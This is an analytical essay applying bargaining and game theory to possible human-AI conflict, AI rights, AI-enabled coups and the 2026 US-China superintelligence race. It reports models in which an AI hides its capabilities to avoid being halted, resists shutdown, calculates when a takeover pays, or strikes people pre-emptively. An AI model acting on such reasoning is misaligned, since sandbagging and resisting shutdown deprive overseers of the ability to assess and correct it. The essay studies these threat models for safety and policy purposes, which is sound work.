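Goldstein uses the bargaining model of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. It starts from the fact that fighting destroys things both sides want. Suppose humans and an AI dispute resources worth 100, and that the winner of a war would take everything but each side would lose 10 by fighting. If both sides think humans have a 60% chance of winning, humans can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a war and the AI can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any split that gives humans between 50 and 70 is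 better than war for both.

This range is 20 wide because the two sides' losses from fighting add up to 20. If the AI lost nothing by fighting, humans could get at most 60, because the AI would not accept less than 40. The model doesn't require either side to care about the other.

### When both sides expect to win

The two sides may disagree about who would win. If humans think they have an 80% chance, they will demand at least 70% of what is in dispute. If the AI thinks it has a 70% chance, it will demand at least 60%. These demands add up to 130%, so no split satisfies both.

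The two sides cannot both be right, since their estimated chances of winning add up to 150%. With these losses from fighting, a deal is impossible whenever the two estimates add up to more than 120%. The problem is excessive optimism rather than uncertainty alone, since two sides that underestimated their chances would have more room for a deal.

Goldstein gives several reasons to expect humans and AI systems to disagree about their chances of winning a war. States can often judge each other's strength by earlier wars and by counting tanks and ships, but humans and AI have never fought a war. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how likely it is to win one. The fighting might be over computer networks, and a biological weapon that devastates people might do nothing to an AI. Humans and AI systems may also analyse the same evidence differently. Goldstein expects humans in particular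 to be overconfident, because many doubt that AI could ever be more than an obedient tool.

Each side also has reason to mislead the other. States often exaggerate their strength to get better terms, but an AI might do better to hide it. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models an AI whose developers would halt it if they knew how capable it was. If the AI loses little by hiding its abilities and the developers are unlikely to catch it, it hides them whether or not it is aligned, because even an aligned AI may value continuing its work. Poor test results would then make humans overconfident, and they might refuse terms they would have accepted if they had known how capable the AI was.

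### When one side is growing stronger

Two sides that agree about everything may still fight if the balance of power is about to change. Suppose humans and an AI are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by going to war. Humans have a 60% chance of winning now, but it will soon fall to 20%. Later, humans could expect only 10 from a war and the AI could expect 70, so any deal would give humans between 10 and 30. Humans would therefore fight now, when they can expect 50.

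The AI would like to prevent this. If it could promise to leave humans 55 permanently, it would keep 45, which is better than the 30 it can expect from an immediate war. But once it is stronger, nothing makes it keep the promise. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but at least one cannot bind itself to keep it. An AI that expects humans to attack for this reason may strike first.

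Small changes in power are less dangerous. If the humans' chance of winning fell only to 40%, a later deal could still give them 50, as much as they can expect from fighting now. Goldstein cites Fearon's argument that rational opponents may be able to keep adjusting their bargains while power shifts gradually. But Goldstein worries that AI will not improve gradually, because new abilities sometimes appear suddenly and AI systems may speed up their own development. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent a sudden shift in power.

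Some bargains would themselves change the balance of power. An AI that accepts an off switch becomes weaker, and so do humans who let an AI improve itself. Even a compromise that allows limited self-improvement would give the AI some new power, which it could use to demand more.

Goldstein therefore suggests capping the growth of AI capabilities. Mohseni recommends finding ways to bind AI systems to future terms while humans can still halt development. If humans wait, the AI systems will have a stronger negotiating position and may be clever enough to evade enforcement of the terms.

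### A war without shared limits

A war between humans and AI need not kill most people. States at war often observe limits, such as not using nuclear weapons, because each expects the other to do the same. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore does best by holding back only if it expects the other to hold back too.

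The economist Thomas Schelling argued that opponents can settle on limits on fighting without discussing them if some limits are obvious to both, such as a shoreline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. Limits are also easier to settle on if both sides have the same kind of thing to lose. A country may spare its enemy's cities partly to protect its own.

AI systems might have no cities, and they might have no civilians either, because any of them might be able to fight. Humans then could not offer to spare AI civilians in return for the safety of their own. Data centres may also be inside human cities, where attacking them would kill people nearby. In a war like this, people who had never harmed or threatened an AI could die in large numbers, many of them in attacks by their own side.

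An AI would probably still have something it wanted to protect, such as stored copies of itself, and the two sides could use that to limit a war. Goldstein mentions a 1955 proposal for nuclear war by the physicist Leo Szilard, in which each side publishes a list of what it would destroy in return for each kind of attack. Humans might match each of their cities to a particular group of data centres. Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that a war could be fought over its borders.

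### The game of mutual attack

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that present law pushes humans and AI systems towards war. An AI is its developer's property, and the developer has good reason to replace it if its goals are even partly wrong. An AI that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth much less than one that shares 80%. The AI, in turn, has reason to resist being replaced. Each side can either ignore the other or attack it by trying to disempower it permanently. The table gives the payoffs they assume.

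| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets more by attacking whatever the other does, so both end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000.

It also gives an AI a reason to harm people who have done nothing to it. Police, soldiers and other officials would probably help a company shut down an AI that resisted. If the AI killed only the chief executive, it would then face a larger group of opponents, so Salib and Goldstein expect it to act against anyone who might take the company's side, "possibly all of humanity". They call this retaliation, but it is closer to threat removal. Everyone shares the danger of replacing the AI, although the company gets most of the benefit.

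The result depends on the assumption that a surprise attack is worth more than peace. If such an attack were worth 2,500 instead of 5,000, a side that expected to be left alone would do better by keeping the peace, and the main danger would be that one side wrongly expected an attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit the situation, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

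### Rights as a way to keep the peace

Threatening punishment, the usual legal response to violence, would not deter an AI that already expects humans to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems something to lose.

They first consider a right for AI systems not to be deleted or given new goals. In their example, companies can still make the AI work for them, but if it obeys, it gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI now does better by obeying than by fighting, which would get it 1,000, and humans do better than if they left it alone.

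The arrangement is fragile because it takes from humans whatever it gives to the AI. If a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile. That would leave them with less than 2,999, so they would do better to leave the AI alone and get 3,000, and the AI could then get 3,999 by attacking them. The AI may also doubt that humans will keep respecting a right that takes so much from them, especially if they fear that the AI is becoming more powerful.

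Salib and Goldstein therefore prefer rights that let both sides gain. They would allow AI systems to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, as corporations already can. An AI might, for example, supply a cure for a cancer in exchange for computing power. Courts can enforce billions of small contracts like this, and together these might make peace worth more than an attack. A court could not enforce a contract in which the two sides agreed not to destroy each other, because the victim could not sue. If AI systems owned property, a court could also punish them by taking it away.

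Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI can get 5,000 from a surprise attack or 3,000 from peace, as in the table, and that trade with humans adds 100 a year to the value of peace. If the AI doesn't mind waiting and expects trade to last more than 20 years, peace is worth more to it than attacking. If trade adds only 10 a year, the AI would have to expect it to last more than 200 years. If both sides could foresee when trade would stop being worthwhile, humans might attack before then for fear of what the AI would do afterward.

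Salib and Goldstein think human work could remain valuable for a long time, even if AI becomes better at everything. Suppose an AI can do research worth $1,000 an hour, and inspecting a factory would take it an hour. A person who needs ten hours for the inspection could charge $500, and the AI would still gain by hiring them. But this works only while the AI's time is scarce. If it could run another copy of itself for $5 an hour, it would pay a person no more than $5 for the whole inspection.

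### Trading with ants

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with us often say that "we don't trade with ants". Grace (2023) replies that this is because we can't tell ants what we want or what we would pay for it. Ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes or looking for leaks, and we can't get this work by force. Grace estimates that a million ants could live on about $3 worth of sugar a day and might clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5, far less than a human cleaner would charge.

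An AI could talk to us, and it could gain from a simple deal even if we had no useful skills, because we could still agree to get out of its way. In the same way, we would gladly leave honey in the garden if this persuaded the ants to leave the house.

But Grace's argument partly depends on ants being able to do things that people can't. She admits that humans will eventually be less useful to AI than ants could be to us. And a deal in which people agree to get out of the AI's way benefits the AI only as long as removing them by force would be more trouble.

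### What happens when the AI stops needing people

Mohseni's main subject is mutualism, a relationship in which both partners are better off than they would be without each other. He argues that mutualism will not last between humans and a far more capable AI unless the AI cares about people.

In his model, humans and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. An AI that doesn't care about people gives them a share only because it needs something from them. If it could produce 60% as much without human help, it would give up at most 40% of the resources to keep that help, and at most 10% if it could produce 90% as much.

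Whether this is enough depends on how much humans need. Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands. People would then need a quarter of all resources to be as well off as before AI, under the formula Mohseni uses. A 40% share would be above that, but a 10% share would be below it. Even when the AI could spare 40%, it might give much less if it were the stronger negotiator.

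People could also get a better deal if they could do damage. An AI that could produce 90% as much without people might still leave them a quarter of the resources if they could destroy more than 15% of its output. Mohseni does not count this as mutualism, because the AI would be better off if there were no people.

Biology offers some precedents. Nearly all complex cells rely on mitochondria, which descend from free-living bacteria. But a microbe called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to do the job it still needed them for.

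Mohseni compares peace with life before AI, not with war, so his conclusion does not imply that humans and AI will fight. People could accept a poor deal because war would be worse. This makes his disagreement with Salib and Goldstein smaller than it appears. They claim that trade can make peace better than war, but they limit this claim to AI systems that still have something to fear or gain from humans.

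Mohseni also assumes that more capable AI will need people less and have less to fear from them. But AI might keep needing people if new kinds of human work keep appearing, or if robots fail to take over the factories and mines that AI depends on. He recommends tracking both how capable AI systems are and how much they still depend on human work, because in his model a very capable AI that depends on people still has to pay them.

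His claim that the AI would eventually have to be almost perfectly aligned also assumes that it can always find a use for more resources. If its goals were easier to satisfy, a modest amount of care might be enough. He also accepts that an AI could leave people as well off as before if it could get everything it wanted without taking anything from them.

### When taking over would pay

An AI may also gain from a takeover because taking over ends the risk that humans will shut it down. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) calculates how much an AI would give up to remove this risk. In the paper's model, the AI earns 1 point for each period in which it operates, and humans may shut it down in any period. The AI can end that risk for good by taking over, but doing so brings a one-time loss of points.

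Whether the AI has reason to fight depends on how much it values the future. Suppose it values a point in the next period 99% as much as a point now, and there is a 1% chance of shutdown in each period. Staying under human control is then worth about 50 points. Taking over is worth 99 points minus whatever the AI loses in doing so, so it does better by taking over if it loses less than about 49 points. The table applies the same formula to other cases.

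| Value of a point one period later | Chance of shutdown per period | Takeover pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 48.75 |
| 99% | 0.1% | 8 |
| 90% | 10% | 3.7 |
| 50% | 50% | Never pays, even if it costs nothing |

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which makes it look much more attractive than it would be to an AI of roughly human ability. If a failed attempt led to shutdown and any attempt lost the AI 10 points, the AI in the first case in the table would need to be about 61% sure of success to justify trying. The model also keeps the chance of shutdown fixed and includes only one AI and one human side.

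Saklakov then considers how humans would respond. If the AI would gain by taking over, humans who know this will try to shut it down first, and the AI has no reason to wait for them. A stable peace requires an AI that would lose by fighting, either because it is aligned or because its losses from an attack would outweigh its gains. Humans must also be able to tell that it would lose, because if they wrongly suspect a peaceful AI, they may attack it anyway. Saklakov adds that checking a complex system's incentives may take an impractical amount of computation.

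The second row of the table suggests that humans could lower the risk by making shutdowns rarer. If the chance of a shutdown fell from 1% to 0.1%, the AI would give up at most 8 points to take over, down from almost 49. But rarer shutdowns would also give people fewer chances to stop an AI that turns out to be dangerous, and the AI would have to believe people's promise to keep shutdowns rare.

### Would treating AI systems well make people safer?

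Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, worry that strict control could provoke the rebellion it is meant to prevent. They quote the researcher Ward's warning that "unjust repression often leads to revolution". They suggest that humans should act more like parents, gradually giving a developing AI more independence and eventually negotiating with it instead of constraining it.

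The comparison with a revolution combines two reasons an AI might rebel. It might resent how humans have treated it, in which case kindness could remove its motive for retribution. Or it might want something that human control prevents it from getting. Kindness would then help only if it included giving the AI what it wanted. More independence could also make a misaligned AI more likely to win a war and take over the world, a risk that parents seldom face with a child.

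On 8 October 2026, Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, which took effect on 12 November, as Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026). The ban covers only extreme cases, and people may still get frustrated with a model, write dark fiction with it or study it. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. Given that uncertainty, the ban is a sensible precaution whether or not an abused model would ever retaliate.

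Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026), he called protecting models' welfare "very dangerous" because a model that learns in training that its welfare matters will be very hard to control.

His objection applies more clearly to training than to the ban. A company can stop people from tormenting a model without teaching the model to value its own survival. But the ban could still affect training, because future models may learn about it from their training text, and Tice and colleagues found that writing about AI affects how models behave. If a model concluded that shutdown would wrong it, it might resist more strongly.

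But a model that doesn't believe its welfare matters may still resist shutdown to finish its task. Researchers could test Suleyman's claim by training two otherwise identical models, telling only one that its welfare matters, and then threatening to replace both. Even if he is right about the danger, that would not settle whether models can suffer.

Another proposal from 2026 is that developers satisfy an AI's unintended wants when doing so takes few resources. For example, training might produce an AI that mainly wants high scores. Developers could give it a nearly perfect score after every task, plus a small bonus for good work, unless they caught it undermining their control. Just as people with enough to eat have less reason to steal food, an AI that reliably gets high scores would have less reason to cheat or seize power to get them.

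Suppose the AI expects to get 40% of what it wants under human control, everything if a takeover succeeds and nothing if it fails. It would then attempt a takeover if its chance of success was above 40%. If developers reliably gave it 95% of what it wanted, it would need a chance above 95%. Giving the AI what it wants also avoids much of Salib and Goldstein's objection to rights that take from humans whatever they give to an AI, because the AI may greatly value a high score that its developers can provide while giving up almost nothing.

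Developers would first have to find out what the AI wants. In trials run for the proposal, Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences of its own, though in one it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, plus $5 if it completed the task. An AI might hide what it wants for fear that developers will disapprove. It might also doubt that they will keep paying, since they control much of what it sees and could deceive it. Humans too have trouble making their promises credible, and keeping small promises to present models is one of the few ways to build a record that later models might trust.

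Satisfying an AI could make it work less hard, because it would have less to gain from trying again after a failure. It could also backfire if the AI had another, more ambitious goal. An AI that mostly wants high scores but also slightly wants to rule the world might try to take over once its scores were high enough, although the risk of losing them would still make it cautious. And if an AI became almost certain that it could take over, giving it even 95% of what it wanted might not prevent a conflict.

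## Is everyone in the same boat?

The people who built a misaligned AI would have no special protection from it. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that losing control of a system stronger than national armies would leave the state that built it extremely vulnerable, along with the rest of humanity. Hinton's prediction that everyone would share the danger is therefore reasonable for the kind of takeover he described. A misaligned AI might spare some people because it needed them or happened to care about them, but citizenship of the country that built it probably wouldn't protect anyone.

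The prediction is much weaker for an AI that stays under control, because very few people may be the ones controlling it.

### AI that obeys a small group

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. It considers AI systems that are better than the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategic planning and hacking. Even dictators depend on other people today, according to a summary of the paper. They need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government, and a coup can fail if enough of these people refuse to take part. A leader who could replace them with AI would no longer need their consent.

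The most direct way for a leader to seize power is to staff the army and the government with AI systems loyal only to that leader. A developer could also give an AI a secret loyalty that its buyers would find hard to detect. The AI might serve a country's army well for years and then follow its developer's orders instead of the government's. Or a few officials in a company or government could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to gain power until they were ready for a coup. According to Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt a coup, and they could succeed even in an established democracy.

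In a coup like this, the plotters would gain what other people lost. A ruler with an obedient AI could find opponents and punish them one by one, and a human ruler may well want revenge, which an AI might not. It is therefore more plausible that an AI would single out enemies if a person were choosing them.

The winners and losers could live in the same country. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence gave a state a decisive advantage over other armies, it would give the few people in control of it a similar advantage over their fellow citizens. An American who supports a race with China to protect democracy could lose democracy at home even if America won. In facing this danger, most Americans have more in common with most Chinese people than with whoever would control the AI.

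Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects audit their systems for secret loyalties and share the most capable ones with several groups. They also want governments to buy AI for critical work from several independent providers. Wider access makes a coup harder, but it also lets more people misuse the AI, for example to design a pathogen.

### Would human takeover be worse than AI takeover?

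In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the technology journalist Carl Franzen (2026) worries more about people using AI to hurt and kill each other. He believes that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence. If it did attack, he expects people could fight back, partly with other AI systems of similar power.

If the orthogonality thesis is right, intelligence doesn't guarantee that an AI would value humanity. Other AI systems would help only if their developers had aligned them successfully, which is harder to count on once a system built by similar methods has turned on people. But Franzen's worry about people doesn't depend on either argument. Humans have often used new technology to oppress each other, which is reason enough to expect them to do it again.

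Even if human takeover is more likely than AI takeover, it might not be worse. A human ruler would almost certainly want some people to stay alive, which makes extinction less likely. The ruler would also share many ordinary human pleasures and attachments, and might create a world that many people would enjoy living in.

People who seize power are rarely the kindest. They may be vengeful or hate particular groups, whereas AI companies at least try to train their systems to behave decently. Some people would even prefer extinction to rule by someone willing to inflict severe suffering on them.

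Whether an AI or a human ruler would be the greater danger depends partly on how hard alignment is. If training reliably gives AI good values, an AI takeover is unlikely, and an AI that took over anyway would probably have kept some of those values. If training often fails, a takeover is more likely and the AI's values would probably be worse. Optimists about alignment therefore have reason to be more afraid of human rulers, while pessimists have reason to be more afraid of the AI. It also matters who the ruler would be. A dictator's cousin may have less to fear from the dictator than a member of a minority the dictator hates, even if the two agree about alignment.

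A human takeover could also lead to an AI takeover. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that attempting a coup with AI would make it very easy for a misaligned system to seize power. The plotters would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup, and they couldn't easily use other people to control it. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) expects AI smarter than people to absorb power instead of granting it to whoever built it. If he is right, the plotters would be in as much danger as everyone else, but this would discourage them only if they believed it.

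### The same danger with different stakes

People who face the same danger can have different reasons to accept it. Suppose that a superintelligence would either kill everyone or provide medicine that gave each person 20 more years of life. A 75-year-old who expects to live another 10 years would get 30 if all went well. Counting only her own years, she gains from building the AI if the chance that it kills everyone is below 67%. A 20-year-old who expects another 60 years gains only if the chance is below 25%. Money can divide people too, since a company's owners might make a fortune from an AI that endangers millions of people who earn nothing from it.

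People also disagree about how likely a takeover is. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years at over 10%. The following week, President Donald Trump played down the need to check AI development and said that winning the competition with China would help deal with the risks, according to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Franzen cites a September survey of about 2,300 people by Blue Rose Research, in which 64% thought it at least somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival, but he notes that a think tank has criticised the firm's AI polls for leading questions. Someone who considers the risk negligible has little reason to give anything up to avoid it, even if they would die in a takeover like everyone else.

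### A race between two states

A simple game with invented payoffs shows why states that share a risk may still not cooperate. Two states each decide whether to race to build a superintelligence. If neither races, each gets 6. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both race, each has an even chance of winning the 10, so each can expect 5. But any race may end in an AI takeover, in which case both states get −100 instead. The table shows what each state can expect.

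| What the states do | 1% chance of takeover in a race | 10% chance of takeover in a race | 10% chance if one races, 15% if both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 each | 6 each | 6 each |
| Only one races | Racer 8.9, other −1 | Racer −1, other −10 | Racer −1, other −10 |
| Both race | 3.95 each | −5.5 each | −10.75 each |

At a 1% risk, for example, a state that races alone can expect 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. Racing is best whatever the rival does. A state that races gets 8.9 instead of 6 if its rival holds back, and 3.95 instead of −1 if its rival races. Both states therefore race and get 3.95 each, although each would get 6 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a takeover would be equally bad for both states.

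At a 10% risk, a state that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too, getting 6 instead of −1. Mutual restraint is now stable, but so is mutual racing, because a state that expects its rival to race gets −5.5 by joining and −10 by staying out. It would suffer from a takeover in either case, but racing gives it a chance of winning. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 39% likely to do the same.

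Joining becomes less attractive if a second racer makes a takeover more likely. If joining raises the risk from 10% to 15%, a state does slightly better by staying out, with −10 instead of −10.75. It should then hold back no matter what it expects its rival to do. The margin is small, though, and if joining raised the risk only to 14%, the state would do better to join.

A common danger therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Both states also have to believe in the danger. If one puts the risk at 1% and the other at 10%, the sceptical state will race, and the worried one will race too because it expects this. Both would prefer a deal that made them hold back, since even the sceptical state would get a payoff of 6 instead of 3.95. But the sceptical state would break the deal if it thought it could get away with it.

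This weakens Hinton's comparison with nuclear war. A government that attacks a nuclear power knows it will probably suffer a nuclear attack in return, whereas one that builds a superintelligence may sincerely believe it will stay in control.

### How much fear and trust restraint requires

A second racer could make a takeover more likely by giving both sides a reason to rush. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI works properly instead of causing a disaster.

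Suppose that ability also varies between 0 and 1, that nobody knows how able any team is, and that each team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Two teams then each choose a safety level of 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If the two teams mind a rival's success only half as much as a disaster, they take every precaution and the risk disappears. In this model, less hostility to a rival has the same effect as more fear of disaster, because all that matters is how bad a team thinks defeat is relative to disaster.

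The chance of disaster for the two hostile teams rises from 50% to 67% if they know each other's abilities. A leading team that sees a rival close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead. States that share information to build trust might therefore increase the danger, because they could also learn how close the race is.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad losing control of AI would have to be for a pause to serve a state's own interest. In its model, a state that wins the race has a 15% chance of losing control, and that loss would harm both states. A pause slows a state down somewhat but removes that risk.

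Their formulas give two thresholds for evenly matched states in a winner-take-all race with little technological uncertainty. If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each state pauses regardless of what the other does. Between these figures, each pauses only if it trusts the other to pause. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide the race.

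Unequal states can want different things even though losing control would hurt them equally. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning when both states behave alike, it will pause on its own once losing control is about as bad as a safe win is good. Taking risks is the trailing state's best chance of catching up, so it will race against a leader that has paused unless losing control is about 3.7 times as bad.

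Roussel and colleagues argue that a stable pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see losing control as a serious danger. As evidence, they cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the safety institutes governments have created since 2023. They acknowledge that their model treats each country as a single rational actor, whereas a governing party may care more about the next election.

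Katzke and Futerman are more confident about cooperation because they think the usual argument for racing undermines itself. It assumes that the first state with a superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. To get that far ahead of every other army and AI system, the AI would probably have to improve extremely quickly, leaving little time to work out how to control it. Losing control of a system that could defeat any army would also be especially dangerous. They conclude that a state would rather hold back if it expected its rival to do the same, as in the game at 10% risk.

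In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. This threshold is much lower than the 39% in the earlier game, but only because they assume that racing alone is worth so little.

They also give an example of a state building a superintelligence despite the danger. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. A government that considers Chinese domination as bad as human extinction will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when he discussed whether the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending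 humanity.

Katzke and Futerman expect inspections to provide the missing trust, because they think a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. Such a difference seems less likely now that the leading developers also sell their systems to the public. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Aguirre wants governments to limit the computing power that developers use, and thinks they could enforce this because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips.

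### Attacking a rival first

States that cannot trust each other may go to war rather than just race to build superintelligence. The commitment problem that could lead humans and AI systems to war also applies between states, so the rivals of a country close to superintelligence would have reason to attack while they still could.

Nuclear weapons increase this danger. A superintelligence might be able to find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or stop its missiles in flight, leaving the rival unable to deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might attack data centres and chip factories before the AI was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to limit the war. The United States would struggle to keep a lead if China could steal its research, but preventing the theft would give China more reason to attack.

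James Fearon, whose theory of war Goldstein applied to AI, doubts that even a superintelligence could overcome every countermeasure a nuclear power might take. Rendall and colleagues reply that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make states quick to attack in a crisis.

The shared danger of an AI takeover could make such an attack more attractive. Suppose, in the earlier game, that one state is racing and the other can stop it with a limited attack. Both would then hold back and get 6, but the attacker would also lose something in the fighting. At a 1% risk of takeover, attacking is better than joining the race only if the attacker loses less than about 2. At a 10% risk, attacking is better even if the attacker loses 11. A government that fears a takeover more may therefore risk more to stop someone else from causing one.

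Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so the United States could provoke a race by trying to win one. However, Roussel and colleagues report that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with investments of more than $53 billion, though Alibaba's ambitions may not reflect the Chinese government's.

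### Cooperation and rivalry in 2026

Hinton's forecast that the danger would force countries to coordinate had its first serious test in 2026. Some of the pressure to coordinate came from AI company employees. In July, more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

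In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also scaled back his company's development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Hinton had told BNN Bloomberg in 2024 that if one company dropped out of the race, the others would keep going. He thought companies might accept spending far more on safety if all of them had to.

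Governments also began to talk. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington in September and agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the two countries also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

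The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. According to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Such a rule could make an accidental war less likely, but it wouldn't stop either country from building a superintelligence.

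Trump also said in Shenzhen that both countries wanted "minimum guardrails" for AI, although he and Xi had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). This was still a change from September, when he said just before the Washington summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, as Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026) reported.

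The rivalry continued throughout. Days after the Washington summit, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. He also said China was trying to develop its own chips. If it succeeds, limits on computing power will be harder to enforce without China's agreement.

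In October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would exempt technology that is already public, and the Chinese commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Export controls can serve safety as well as competition, and a rival cannot easily tell which aim matters more to the country imposing them.

Cooperation within the United States has mostly been voluntary. On 29 September, Trump and companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported.

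In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei called for binding rules that would require risk assessments and let governments block risky training. He also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to benefit themselves. Sacks could be wrong about Amodei's motives and still have identified a real obstacle, since others have reason to be suspicious when the people who warn of a common danger also stand to gain from the rules they propose.

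These agreements support only a weak version of Hinton's forecast. The two governments have agreed to talk and to keep humans involved in military decisions, but they have announced no limit on how powerful either country's AI may become. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes strong joint action very difficult.

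The race game suggests two explanations for this, which call for different remedies. Trump's view that winning would help deal with the risks fits a government that thinks a takeover is unlikely. Better evidence of the danger might change its mind. Amodei's concern about Chinese companies is more like the position of a state that would hold back if it trusted its rival. He is already worried about the danger, so more evidence of it won't help much, but a reliable way to check what Chinese companies are doing might. Distrust between the governments is also part of the problem, since each sees the other as the obstacle to a global safety strategy, according to PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026).

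Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If they agreed to limit the training of more powerful systems and let inspectors check compliance, that would be much better evidence for Hinton's forecast than another promise to talk.
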